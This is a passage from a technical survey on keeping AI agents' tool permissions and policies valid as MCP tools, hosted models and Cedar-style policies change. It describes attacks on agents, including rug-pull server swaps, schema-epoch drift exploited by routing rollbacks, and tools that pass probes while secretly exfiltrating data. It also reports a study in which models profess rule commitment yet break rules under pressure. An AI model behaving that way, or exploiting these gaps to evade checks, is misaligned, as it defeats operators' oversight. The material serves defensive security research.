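Asking the owner after any change to the input schema is a stronger alternative to SchemaCaps. It needs no checking program, so it can't fail as the earlier version of SchemaCaps did. It would also alert the owner when a server combines a hidden change with a narrower schema, which SchemaCaps accepts silently. However, it produces nearly twice as many requests on existing tools. The relative gap shrinks when new tools are included, because they require a request under every rule. With the 907 tools that servers added during the period, the totals are 1,552 requests for SchemaCaps and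 2,104 for the simpler rule, so SchemaCaps saves about a quarter. A company with a handful of tools that rarely change might reasonably prefer the simpler rule.

People who often see such requests may learn to click "approve" without reading them, so a stricter rule could protect them less. AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval can lead to "approval fatigue", and Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping". The worry is plausible, but AWS gives no data and Ameur and colleagues ran no user study, so neither source shows how quickly people stop reading requests about tool updates or how many dangerous changes they would then accept.

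Some of the burden is avoidable. The figures count each tool separately, but the 84 flagged changes arrived in 20 package updates, so a client that grouped its requests by update could present them on 20 screens. A company can also send the requests to the policy's owner, who knows what the refund limit is for, instead of to the employee using the agent.

The policy could make some requests unnecessary. If the refund policy rejected every call that sets `currency`, the new argument wouldn't let the agent do anything new. But the owner can't write that rule in advance, because AgentCore's validation rejects a policy that names an argument the tool doesn't have. SchemaCaps doesn't yet use the policy to decide whether to suspend a tool, which Ameur and colleagues list as an open problem.

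### What MCP clients check today

In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. They built a test server that changes its file-reading tool mid-session. The tool keeps its name and description, but it loses a restriction on which files it can read and gains a `webhookUrl` argument. They ran four products, read the source code of one, and relied on documentation for the other three.

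| Product | What happens when the schema widens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Sends the widened call without comparing schemas | Test and source code |
| MCP Python SDK | Sends the widened call | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change | Test and source code |
| mcp-scan | No warning, because it compared descriptions only | Test and source code |
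| VS Code | Approval survives, because it is tied to the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the tool list; permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| Cursor | Could not be determined | Documentation |

None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again. The first three in the table are software kits for building clients, so a developer could add the check. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, likewise found in March that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. It describes the attack this makes possible, a rug pull, in which an operator gets a server through security review with harmless tools, then replaces them.

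### Whether AgentCore checks old policies again

AgentCore checks a policy when its owner submits it or attaches it to a gateway, and validates it again when the owner revises it, according to AWS's *update_policy* and *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*.

A change in the tools is not one of these occasions. AWS's *MCP servers targets* explains how a gateway picks up such changes but describes no check of existing policies. By default, the gateway keeps a catalogue of each server's tools and refreshes it when someone creates or updates the connection to the server, or calls a synchronisation operation. AWS advises owners to call that operation whenever the server's definitions change. In "dynamic" mode, the gateway instead forwards each request for the tool list to the server. Owners can also supply a fixed schema, which rules out synchronisation until they remove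 it.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service automatically ends sessions in progress when an owner adds or updates a rule that depends on a session's history, because the recorded history no longer matches the rules. AWS doesn't document any recheck of policies after a tool change. The service may do one anyway, but an owner has no basis for relying on it.

Owners can choose between two validation modes when they submit a policy. In `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, the default for new policies, the service rejects the policy if it finds any problem. In `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, the full analysis still runs but no longer blocks the policy, according to the AWS programming reference. According to the AWS tutorial, the service runs only the schema checks in this mode and skips the deeper analysis of what the policy means. Either way, a policy that would fail the deeper analysis can take effect.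 The reference suggests this mode for testing or for periods when the schema is "evolving". If an owner follows that suggestion in production, the deeper analysis stops blocking faulty policies just when the tools are changing. AWS recommends the default mode for production.

Resubmitting the policy after each synchronisation should make the service validate it against the current tools. That would catch a renamed `amount`, because the policy would then refer to an argument that no longer exists. It would not catch the addition of `currency`. The condition `context.input.amount < 500` is still well formed, and the rule still permits some refunds and refuses others, so the analysis finds no problem. To notice the new argument, the retailer has to save the old tool list before synchronising and compare it with the new one.

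## Tool and model changes that the interface does not show

A saved tool list shows only the changes a server publishes. In the GitHub example, a call that leaves out the `private` field creates a public repository under version 1.3 and a private one under version 1.4.

GitHub's published tool definition changed along with this default, so a careful client could have noticed the change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* also describes two cases in which the relevant part of the definition stayed the same. The first is the reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program. Release 2025.11.25 can treat an argument as one of Git's own command options, and the researchers used this to create a file with a tool that should only compare files. Release 2025.12.18 rejects the same argument. The second is DBHub, the database server whose read-only mode let a call change data in version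 0.22.2 but not in version 0.22.6.

Two programs can accept the same arguments and do different things, so SchemaCaps, or any other comparison of schemas, cannot detect the changes in the Git and DBHub cases.

### Calls that wait while the server changes

A model writes a call after reading a tool's definition, but the message sent to the server contains only the tool's name and the arguments, not the version of the tool the model had read about. Before the message arrives, a manager may have to approve the call, the connection may drop, or an operator may replace the server.

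The paper uses the term schema epoch for a published definition together with the program, configuration and other security-relevant context behind it. Schema-epoch drift occurs when a call formed under one epoch runs under another that gives the same call a different security effect. For example, an agent that needs a private repository reads the definition from version 1.4, in which repositories are private by default, and correctly leaves out `private`. While the request waits for a manager's approval, an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3, in which repositories are public by default. When the manager approves the request, the server creates a public repository.

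The refund tool could fail in the same way. Suppose it takes amounts in cents, and a call for 450, meaning $4.50, waits overnight for approval. If the provider switches to dollars before morning, the customer receives $450, and the policy allows it because 450 is below its limit of 500.

The researchers reproduced the failure with a hosted OpenAI model and the permission step of OpenAI's Codex program. They changed a test tool's default recipient while calls waited for permission, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient. In another test, an ordinary rolling update replaced version 1.4 of the GitHub server with 1.3, and every waiting call then requested a public repository. An attacker who controls only call routing could cause the same result by taking the newer servers out of service.

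### Choosing the successor in advance

The paper's remedy is formation-consistent dispatch (FCD), which attaches to each call a record of the version it was written for. A gateway sends the call to that version while that version still accepts calls. After the operator retires it, the gateway may send the call to one successor, but only if the record already names that successor.

To decide whether a successor is suitable, FCD needs to know what its code would do with this particular call. The process has four steps:

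1. Before a release enters service, an analysis program reads its source code and writes an effect summary, a set of rules that turn arguments into effects. The summary for GitHub 1.4 has a rule that treats a missing `private` as true, and the summary for 1.3 treats it as false.
2. When the model forms a call, the program that runs the agent writes a contract for it, such as "create a repository called project-x, no more visible than private".
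3. A verifier applies the successor's summary to the call. If every effect fits the contract, the record names that successor.
4. Immediately before the effect, a final check confirms that the program and configuration about to act are the ones the gateway selected.

The first step depends on a profile, which a person writes and reviews for each tool. It specifies which part of the code to read, which arguments the summary covers and which effects it models. Write *E* for the effects that the successor would really have, *S* for those in the summary and *C* for those that the contract permits. The safety argument is

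*E* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *C*

Software checks that the summary fits the contract. Whether the summary includes every relevant effect depends on the reviewed profile, so an omission in the profile can let an unsafe call through.

FCD also has a rule that a waiting call's authority may only shrink. If *A*(*t*) is the set of versions that may carry out the call at time *t*, then for any later time *t′*

*A*(*t′*) ⊆ *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(0)

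The starting set *A*(0) contains the original version and at most one successor. Versions can be removed when a certificate expires or is revoked, but none can be added. Even if a reviewer later certifies a third version as safe, the waiting call can't use it, so the agent has to form a new call and obtain any required approval again. This rule is stricter than safety alone requires. The paper acknowledges that an organisation might instead approve any future version that meets the contract, which would give the operator more freedom. The strict rule suits approvals that cover a particular program as well as a particular effect.

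The successor also has to wait until the original version has finished all the calls it accepted, including any whose outcome is uncertain. Otherwise, both versions might carry out the same refund.

### Results on 32 releases and six waiting calls

The researchers wrote profiles for the Git, DBHub, GitHub and Azure servers and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles needed no release-specific changes for 29 of them. In the other three, all from DBHub, the developers had moved the relevant code to other modules, so the analysis stopped and referred the releases to a person. This shows that a profile can keep working across many releases. It isn't a basis for estimating how many MCP tools the method could handle, because the releases came from before and after known security changes in four products.

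A separate test compared FCD with three simpler rules. The researchers formed six calls under GitHub 1.4, retired that version and left 1.3 as the only replacement. Three calls set `private` to true, and three left it out.

| Rule after version 1.4 retires | Completed with `private` set to true | Completed with `private` left out | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
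| Deny the whole replacement release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Approve the whole replacement release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| FCD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Six calls of two kinds can't establish an error rate, but they show why a decision about a whole release is too coarse, since version 1.3 is safe for one kind of call and unsafe for the other. Pinning and blanket denial both avoid the public repositories, but somebody must then approve all six requests again.

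The optimised version of FCD, running on cloud servers, added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls came one at a time. With 32 requests in progress at once, throughput fell to 62.7% of the unprotected system's. Access is a larger obstacle for the retailer, because FCD requires the tool's source code and a final check beside the component that produces the effect, and the payment provider controls both. The provider could adopt FCD, but the retailer can only test the tool from outside.

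### Testing a tool by calling it

Chen and colleagues tracked 59 tools with ProbeID, a system that sends test calls known as probes. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid calls from the tool's schema, using boundary values, listed options and different combinations of optional fields. It stores the replies after removing details that normally vary, such as timestamps.

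Before the agent relies on the tool, ProbeID repeats a secret selection of the earlier test calls and scores how much each new reply differs from the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepts the tool if the average score is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unidentified. If several tools are presented as the approved one, ProbeID picks the closest match, unless two are too close to tell apart. Keeping the selection secret makes it harder for a dishonest server to answer the tests correctly and misbehave on other calls.

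The number of probes needed depends on how much of the tool's behaviour has changed. If the new version answers differently on a fraction φ of inputs, *m* random probes find at least one difference with probability

1 − (1 − φ)<sup>*m*</sup>

A switch from cents to dollars affects every refund, so one probe that reveals the amount paid is enough. A change that affects one input in twenty takes 59 probes for a 95% chance of at least one differing reply. ProbeID needs more evidence than that because its threshold allows for chance variation. When Chen and colleagues altered one answer in twenty, the original rule still accepted 14 of 22 local tools after using all the stored probes. They later tightened the thresholds to catch smaller changes, but the version that scores partial differences then refused every legitimate update they tried that changed a tool's answers. A person still has to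 judge whether a detected difference matters.

Hidden changes can be gradual. In the 77-day record, the AWS documentation tool's replies differed from its original ones by 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days, and the maximum amount by day 55. Two other tools on the same server never changed. The tools that changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers did so only once.

Chen and colleagues applied one fixed rule to the final replies, using at most 32 probes per tool and testing only whether each reply was identical. The rule refused three of the seven changed tools. Of the other four, three had only one stored probe and the fourth had given inconsistent replies from the start, so the threshold was above the largest possible difference and the rule could not have refused them. A company that uses such a rule should check that every tool has enough probes for the rule to be able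 to refuse it. It should also check what the stored replies contain, because ten of the 35 tools that behaved consistently had returned an error message for every probe, which reveals little about what they do when they work.

### What the probes could not reach

To see whether these checks protect an agent, the researchers ran 16 benchmark tasks on four servers for calculation and unit conversion. They replaced the servers with copies that had the same names and descriptions but gave some wrong answers, then compared each answer with the genuine server's.

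| Check before use | Wrong answers received | Tasks affected | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial differences, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Identical or not, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

Neither check rejected a genuine server in the corresponding control runs. The simpler check performed about as well using a fifteenth as many probes, but Chen and colleagues chose its settings after seeing earlier results.

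In both checked runs, all the wrong answers that got through came from the same two tools. One computes a property of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The generated probes used names that had not been stored, so the genuine and altered versions both returned an error that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool takes a complicated list of requests. The generator could produce only seven different probes for it, and none tested the altered conversions. Repeating these probes would not have helped. The benchmark recorded full task success with and without the wrong answers, so a company watching only that score would have seen no problem.

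A refund tool is harder to probe than a calculator because a successful probe issues a real refund. For tools that change data, Chen and colleagues recommend probing a test copy that resets each time, which worked on a small data store they built. A payment provider may offer a test service, but the retailer then has to assume that it runs the same code as the live one. ProbeID also checks only replies, so a tool that gives correct answers while secretly sending customer data elsewhere would pass. If the retailer compares each refund call with the payment that leaves its bank account, it will notice a switch from cents to dollars, but only after the first affected refund.

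### When the hosted model changes

Most companies use their model through a provider's API, so the model too can change while the interface stays the same. The provider can alter the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its hidden instructions, the safety filters around it or the hardware it runs on. The proof about the refund limit still holds after any of these changes. However, the model may stop following rules that exist only in its instructions, and test results for the old model may no longer apply.

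To reduce this risk, *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends that customers request a fixed snapshot such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` instead of an alias such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider may point to a newer model. It also recommends recording the snapshot's name with every run. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias `deepseek-chat` stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

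Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented how to pin a snapshot, and only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request, with its instructions and filters, was the one in the published safety evaluation. The model name returned with a reply is the provider's own statement. Customers therefore have to trust providers' promises about snapshots, though these findings don't show that providers break them. Stronger evidence is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a fingerprint of its contents.

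Fixed test prompts can reveal some undisclosed model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they looked for shifts well outside the usual range. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed the details of a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. At GPT-4.1 prices, the test costs about 14 cents a year per model.

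Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. For the rest, they search for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the model can then change which word appears in the answer.

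*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples 800 short replies from a model every few hours and compares them with an earlier set. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model version, a compressed model and different serving software at the next sample. When it raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such a switch may not affect whether the agent follows its rules, so an alarm gives little information about the policy but is a reason to run tests that measure compliance.

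### Whether a new model follows the same rules

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured what happens to rule-following when a company replaces only the model. They gave three models the same role description, record of past decisions and rules. The models then made multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure from a deadline or a manager to break a rule. The experiment had 5,760 runs, including repeats and control conditions.

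| Model | Decisions that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.2% |

Switching from Gemma to GLM would roughly double violations under identical instructions, while switching between GLM and DeepSeek would make no measurable difference. Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking a new model whether it will comply is a useless test.

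The role description and record of past decisions raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models. Instructions that a company has refined on one model may therefore not improve compliance in the model that replaces it.

The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs. They also deliberately swapped models from different developers, so their figures don't show how often a provider's routine update changes compliance. The figures are still a good reason to repeat behavioural tests after a known model change.

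### Staying on the old version

One response to these changes is to approve a single version of everything and never update. The certificate describes a particular configuration, so its assumptions about the code remain as true as they were at approval if that configuration stays the same. The company doesn't have to review new arguments or repeat tests, and it avoids updates that contain new faults or, as in a rug pull, malicious code. It can also learn the old version's faults and write policy rules to work around them.

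The problem with this is that the old version can be the unsafe one, as it is in the Git and DBHub cases. For DBHub version 0.22.2, a certificate that assumed read-only mode prevents changes to the database would have been wrong from the start. Keeping that version preserves the fault, while updating removes it. The developers of both servers have published security advisories about these faults, so attackers can read about them too.

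The older GitHub release also has the riskier default, and an older release of Microsoft's Azure server opens every new data store to the public network, with no working option to prevent it. The four cases refute the idea that a version is safe because it was approved. They can't establish that newer releases are usually safer, because the researchers picked them to show changes in security. Desktop Commander's new `shell` argument, for example, made the newer release less safe.

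Permanent pinning is often impossible because the retailer can't keep an old version of a payment server that another company runs, and model providers retire their snapshots. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, according to Abraham and Bucknall, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. Where pinning is possible, it has to include the supporting libraries as well as the server.

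Pinning is more useful for controlling when a change happens. The retailer can hold a version until it has checked the next one, and move quickly when a release fixes a security fault. Rolling back needs the same check as upgrading. For example, going back from DBHub 0.22.6 to 0.22.2 restores a read-only mode in which the agent can write.

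## Revising the policy itself

The retailer will eventually have to edit its policy. It may want to block the new `currency` argument, convert its limit to cents, or let John refund exactly $500. Each edit requires a new proof, but a proof about the refund limit covers only what the agent must not do. It doesn't rule out an edit that stops the agent from doing its job.

The retailer therefore has to check both that the new policy still forbids everything it should (safety) and that it still allows all the legitimate work the old one allowed (workflow preservation). Both checks are necessary because a policy that refuses every call would pass only the first, and one that permits every call would pass only the second.

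Cedar judges each request separately, so a solver can answer both questions by comparing sets of requests. Write [*P*] for the requests that the old policy permits and [*P′*] for those that the new one permits. Owners can write many requirements as Cedar policies too, as *AutoCedar* (2026) points out, so let [*L*] be the requests permitted by a policy that allows any refund of at most 500 and nothing else. The two tests are

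safety: [*P′*] ⊆ [*L*]

preservation: [*P*] ⊆ [*P′*]

Changing John's condition from "less than 500" to "at most 500" passes both tests. Lowering the limit to 300 correctly fails the preservation test, because the retailer wants to stop the larger refunds. For an edit like that, the retailer should replace [*P*] with the set of calls it wants to keep.

### Comparing what two policies do

Change-impact analysis compares the decisions produced by two versions of a policy, while the text comparison that programmers usually use to review an edit shows only which lines changed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a company that finds confidential information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the access policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone, but doesn't know what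 else the edit changed.

The tool Margrave finds all the requests on which two versions of a policy disagree. In one example, a university lets faculty assign grades and then adds teaching assistants to the policy. A careless edit gives the assistants all the rights of faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted combinations of role, grade type and action, and four of them involve students' external grades, for which only faculty should be responsible. Users don't have to write down a property beforehand, but they do have to read the list and notice that external grades don't belong on it.

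Margrave distinguishes sixteen pairs of old and new outcomes, so an administrator can ask only for the denials that became permissions, or only for the permissions that became denials. Fisler and colleagues chose not to rank either direction as more dangerous, because some edits are meant to publish information. On the computers of the time, loading a policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions of a real conference-management policy then took 2 milliseconds. A later version, documented in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, compares policies with a single command and illustrates each difference with a concrete scenario, such as a reviewer reading a paper despite a conflict of interest.

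Cedar Analysis also compares the decisions of two versions of a policy set. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the program classifies the new version as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other refuses. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service has one long rule that lets users view and comment on their own photos, and on anyone's non-private PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits this into three short rules: owners may see their photos, everyone may see PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may see private files.

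In the new text, the ban on private files also overrides the owners' permission, so owners can no longer see their own private photos, even though the text reads like a tidier version of the old one. The program reports that the new version is less permissive. When the developer makes the ban an exception to the PNG and JPEG rule, the program reports that the new version is equivalent to the old one.

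*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five analyses of this kind are sound and complete. If an analysis reports that the new policy permits everything the old one did, this holds for every possible request. If it reports that the new policy does not, it can produce an actual request that the old policy permits and the new one refuses. The proof assumes that the underlying solver is correct, and it covers only the Lean version of the analyses. AWS runs a version rewritten in Rust, which it tests against the Lean version every day. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

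The retailer could still misuse these tools. Version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line program compares policies for only one combination of user type, action and resource type at a time, so a comparison for the refund tool doesn't cover the email tool. The program also ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks to fill in, though it prints a warning. According to Cedar's specification, two `forbid` rules always count as equivalent if each is treated as a complete policy set, because each set denies everything. The retailer should compare the whole old policy with the whole new one.

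### Edits that leave the policy text alone

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured how misleading the text of an edit can be. They made 90 single edits to an agreement that controls which fields of a trade document an agent may read, and evaluated 344,512 requests before and after each edit.

Of the 84 edits to the policy text, 15 did not change what the agent could do or had to do. The researchers also tried a program that reads a comparison of the old and new text and flags edits that seem to loosen the policy. When it applied its rules literally, it missed 33 of the 69 edits that had an effect. More than half of the missed edits narrowed a prohibition without deleting it. When it applied the rules broadly, it flagged all 84 edits, including the 15 that had no effect.

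The other six edits each moved one field, such as the name of the company receiving the goods, into a less sensitive class without changing the policy text. All six changed what the agent could read. Moving a field from "identities" to "public facts" allowed 80 requests that the policy had denied, and reduced the number of fields covered by a duty to anonymise identities from three to two. Lee and Lee designed their edits to test for this problem, so the counts don't show how often it happens in practice.

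A semantic comparison of only the two policies would also miss these six edits, because the policies are identical. The retailer would have the same problem with a rule that lets managers issue larger refunds. Adding a shop assistant to the group of managers changes who can issue them without changing the policy file. A change review therefore has to include the groups, labels and classifications that the policy refers to.

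### When one call uses up another's permission

Comparing single requests is also not enough when permissions can run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies policies in which each permission has a quota, such as one email or five messages. The system keeps a ledger that lists the permissions in order and records how often the agent has used each one. It counts each call against the first permission on the list that covers the call and has quota left. If there is none, it refuses the call.

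Suppose a task allows the agent to delete objects A and B once each. The list contains the permission to delete B, followed by the permission to delete A. The agent deletes A first, then B. When it deletes A, the system skips the B permission, which doesn't match, and uses up the A permission. When it deletes B, the system uses up the B permission, and the task is complete.

Now an administrator widens the B permission to cover either object. When the agent deletes A, the widened permission matches and comes first, so the system counts the deletion against its quota. If the agent then asks to delete B, the system refuses, because the widened permission has no quota left and the other permission covers only A. If the agent asks to delete A a second time instead, the system allows it. If the deletions were refunds on two customers' orders, the edited policy could let the agent refund one customer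 twice and block the other's refund.

The administrator could have left both permissions alone and appended another permission for A at the end of the list. That edit keeps every sequence that used to work, but it also allows A twice:

| Sequence of deletions | Original list | B permission widened to A or B | Second A permission appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed | B refused | Allowed |
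| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A | Second A refused | Allowed | Allowed |

Comparing single requests shows no difference between the original list and the widened one, because both allow either A or B to be deleted at the start of a task. A test that happens to delete B first also succeeds under both lists.

Shivakumar and colleagues trace this effect to Barth and Mitchell (2006), who studied licences for digital music in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*. In one of their examples, a licence gives one play of song a, b or c and, under a separate right with an expiry date, one play of song d. The music player uses dated rights first. If the publisher widens the dated right to cover a or d, a listener who plays a first uses up that right and can no longer play d. The original licence allows 11 sequences of up to two plays. The widened licence allows 15, but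 these include only 10 of the original 11. A revised policy can therefore allow more sequences in total and still remove one that the customer had before.

A better rule for choosing which permission to count a call against would not solve the problem in general, because the system doesn't know which call comes next. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used once. If the agent calls A first, the system has to count it against one of them. Using the A-or-B permission blocks a later call to B, and using the A-or-C permission blocks a later call to C. A system that could reassign earlier calls to different permissions would avoid this, but in the deletion example it would still let the agent delete A twice.

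### Showing that no workflow is lost

An agent can make any number of calls, so nobody can test every sequence. Shivakumar and colleagues instead look for a simulation between the old and new ledgers. Write *u* for the usage counts in the old ledger and *u′* for those in the new one. A simulation is a set *R* of pairs (*u*, *u′*) that meets two conditions:

1. *R* contains the starting pair, in which the agent has used nothing.
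2. Whenever *R* contains (*u*, *u′*) and the old ledger accepts a call, the new ledger accepts it too, and *R* contains the pair of counts that results.

If such a set exists, the new policy accepts every sequence that the old one accepts. The starting pair is in *R*, so the new ledger accepts any first call that the old one accepts. The resulting pair is also in *R*, so the same is true of the next call, and so on for sequences of any length.

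For the appended permission, *R* can consist of the pairs in which the two original permissions have equal counts and the appended one is unused. Any call that the old ledger accepts counts against the same permission in both ledgers, so the pair stays in *R*. No simulation exists for the widened permission. After A is deleted, the old ledger still has its B permission, but the new one has only an A permission. The old ledger would then accept a deletion of B and the new one wouldn't, which breaks the second condition.

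Three kinds of revision always have a simulation, so a program can approve them without searching for one:

- **Appending permissions at the end of the list.** The system reaches them only after every earlier permission has failed to cover the call.
- **Raising a quota.** The simulation here consists of the pairs in which every permission has at least as much quota left in the new ledger as in the old. If the old ledger charges some permission, the new ledger charges the same one or an earlier one. It charges an earlier one only if the old ledger had already exhausted that permission, so the new ledger still has at least as much left everywhere.
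- **Reordering independent permissions.** Two permissions are independent if no call matches both, in which case their order can't affect which one the system charges.

The order of overlapping permissions matters. If the A-or-B permission is listed before the A-or-C permission, the agent can delete A and then C. If the order is reversed, deleting A uses up the permission the agent needs to delete C.

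For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a set *R*, and Lean checks that *R* meets both conditions. A rejection means only that the checker could not rule out the loss of a workflow.

### Fifty-one revisions and a second email

To test the method, Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every sequence that each version allowed and found that 21 revisions preserved all the old workflows. The checker certified exactly those 21. It approved 16 from their structure alone and five by checking a proposed simulation. The researchers then ran the workflows lost in the other 30 revisions and confirmed each loss.

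The perfect score is on revisions that the researchers wrote themselves, nearly half of which only reorder one list. They acknowledge that these aren't a representative sample of developers' edits. They also tested one real edit, from the open-source program Dyad, whose developers raised a quota of free messages from five to ten, and the checker certified it. However, the formal model leaves out how Dyad gives the quota back when a message fails and resets it after a time, so the result covers only successful messages within a single period.

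Certified revisions can still be unsafe. The table below shows edits to the original deletion list, for which the researchers specified six legitimate workflows: deleting object A alone, deleting object B alone, and deleting both in either order, as separate calls or as one combined call. They forbade deleting either object twice or deleting a third object, C.

| Edit to the list | Workflows kept | Forbidden deletion possible |
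|---|---|---|
| Reverse the two permissions | 6 of 6 | No |
| Append a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Raise the quota for B | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Append a permission for C | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Widen the A permission to A or C | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Widen the B permission to A or B | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the A permission | 1 of 6 | No |

In a more realistic case, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and email her the result once. Raising the quota for directory lookups from one to two lets the agent check the address again before sending. Raising the quota for emails from one to two lets it send a second email if a reviewer approves it, although the task allows only one. The checker correctly certifies both changes, because it tests only for lost workflows and neither change removes any.

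Finding the second email required a separate search for forbidden sequences, which takes much longer than checking a revision for lost workflows. That check took about a tenth of a second in the researchers' timing tests and covered sequences of every length. The search through the email task took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and over two and a half minutes for up to eight. It found no violation with a quota of one email and found the repeated email with a quota of two. Someone also has to specify that a second email is forbidden, because the same revision would be correct if the company had decided to allow reminders.

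### What the Lean proofs take for granted

The preservation theorem compares two runs of a task that differ only in their policy. Both runs start fresh, and the tools, content scanners and human reviewers give the same responses in both. A failed call still uses up quota. Each run handles one call at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that have several calls in progress at once.

Lean checks the code that matches calls to permissions and that deducts usage from the quotas. The company still has to trust the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools. It also has to trust each tool's declared effects. In one experiment, the researchers registered a tool for deleting several objects but declared fewer deletions than it performed, and the system allowed an undeclared deletion.

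The theorem assumes that the tools stay the same, which limits what it can prove about a repair made after a tool change. Suppose the payment provider switches from dollars to cents and the retailer multiplies its limit by 100. The theorem applies to a comparison of the old and new limits on the provider's new tool, but it can't prove that customers will get the same refunds as before the switch, because that comparison involves two different tools.

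Agenra's checker works only on policies in its own language, so it can't replace the formal analysis that a retailer gives up by using Dogwood's history conditions.

### Tightening a policy in a hurry

After an incident, a company may not have time to fully check a policy change before making it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes separate procedures for loosening and tightening a policy. Two people must sign any change that gives agents more authority before it takes effect. Either of them can impose a restriction immediately and notify others afterwards, on the grounds that refusing a call "creates no new security risk". The company then tracks how much legitimate work the restriction blocks.

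This is a sensible order of priorities when an agent is paying out money it shouldn't, and in Cedar the reasoning is sound, because permitting fewer requests can't make any other request succeed. With quotas, it depends on the form of the restriction. In the deletion example, narrowing the widened list's A-or-B permission back to B alone only removes authority, yet the agent can now delete A and then B, which it couldn't do under the widened list. That sequence is legitimate here, but in another task the newly allowed sequence could be one the company needs to block.

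Lowering a quota or deleting a whole permission can't have this effect. Raising a quota never removes a sequence, so lowering one never adds any, and deleting a permission is the same as lowering its quota to zero. A company that uses Agenra's kind of ledger should therefore make emergency restrictions in one of these two ways, and narrow individual permissions only when it has time to check the result.

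## Rechecking only what a change affects

A company may have proved dozens of properties about its agent, and after each change to a tool or policy it has to decide which of them to prove again. Incremental reverification rechecks only the proofs that the change can affect and reuses the rest. This is safe only if the company has a complete record of what each proof relies on.

The practice comes from ordinary software. Programmers change a large body of code many times a day, and a checker that started from scratch each time would fall behind. Peter O'Hearn's 2018 paper *Continuous Reasoning* named the practice and drew on Facebook's experience with Infer, a program that looks for errors in code. When a programmer submits a change for review, Infer analyses only the changed functions and the functions they affect, as *Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (2022) explains. Researchers had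 published incremental algorithms decades earlier, but making the approach work on an industrial codebase was new.

For ordinary code, rechecking only what a change affects can be much faster than starting over. *An Incremental Algorithm for Algebraic Program Analysis* (2024) describes a method that repeated one standard analysis of changed programs in 44 milliseconds, compared with about seven seconds from scratch.

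### Tracing a change to the proofs it affects

*Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns agents that design hardware and software for AI, sets out a procedure that also suits policies:

1. For each obligation, meaning a single statement that needs a proof, record the definitions, assumptions and other results that its proof uses.
2. After a change, mark everything that is different, and then every proof that uses a marked item, either directly or through another proof.
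3. Recheck the marked proofs in order, so that each one relies only on results that have already passed.
4. Keep all the other proofs.

The paper proves that this reuse is sound if the record is complete and contains no circular dependencies. A proof checker such as Lean can record which earlier results a proof uses. But a person has to record the assumptions about outside tools, such as whether the payment provider counts in dollars or cents, and the procedure would not detect a missing one.

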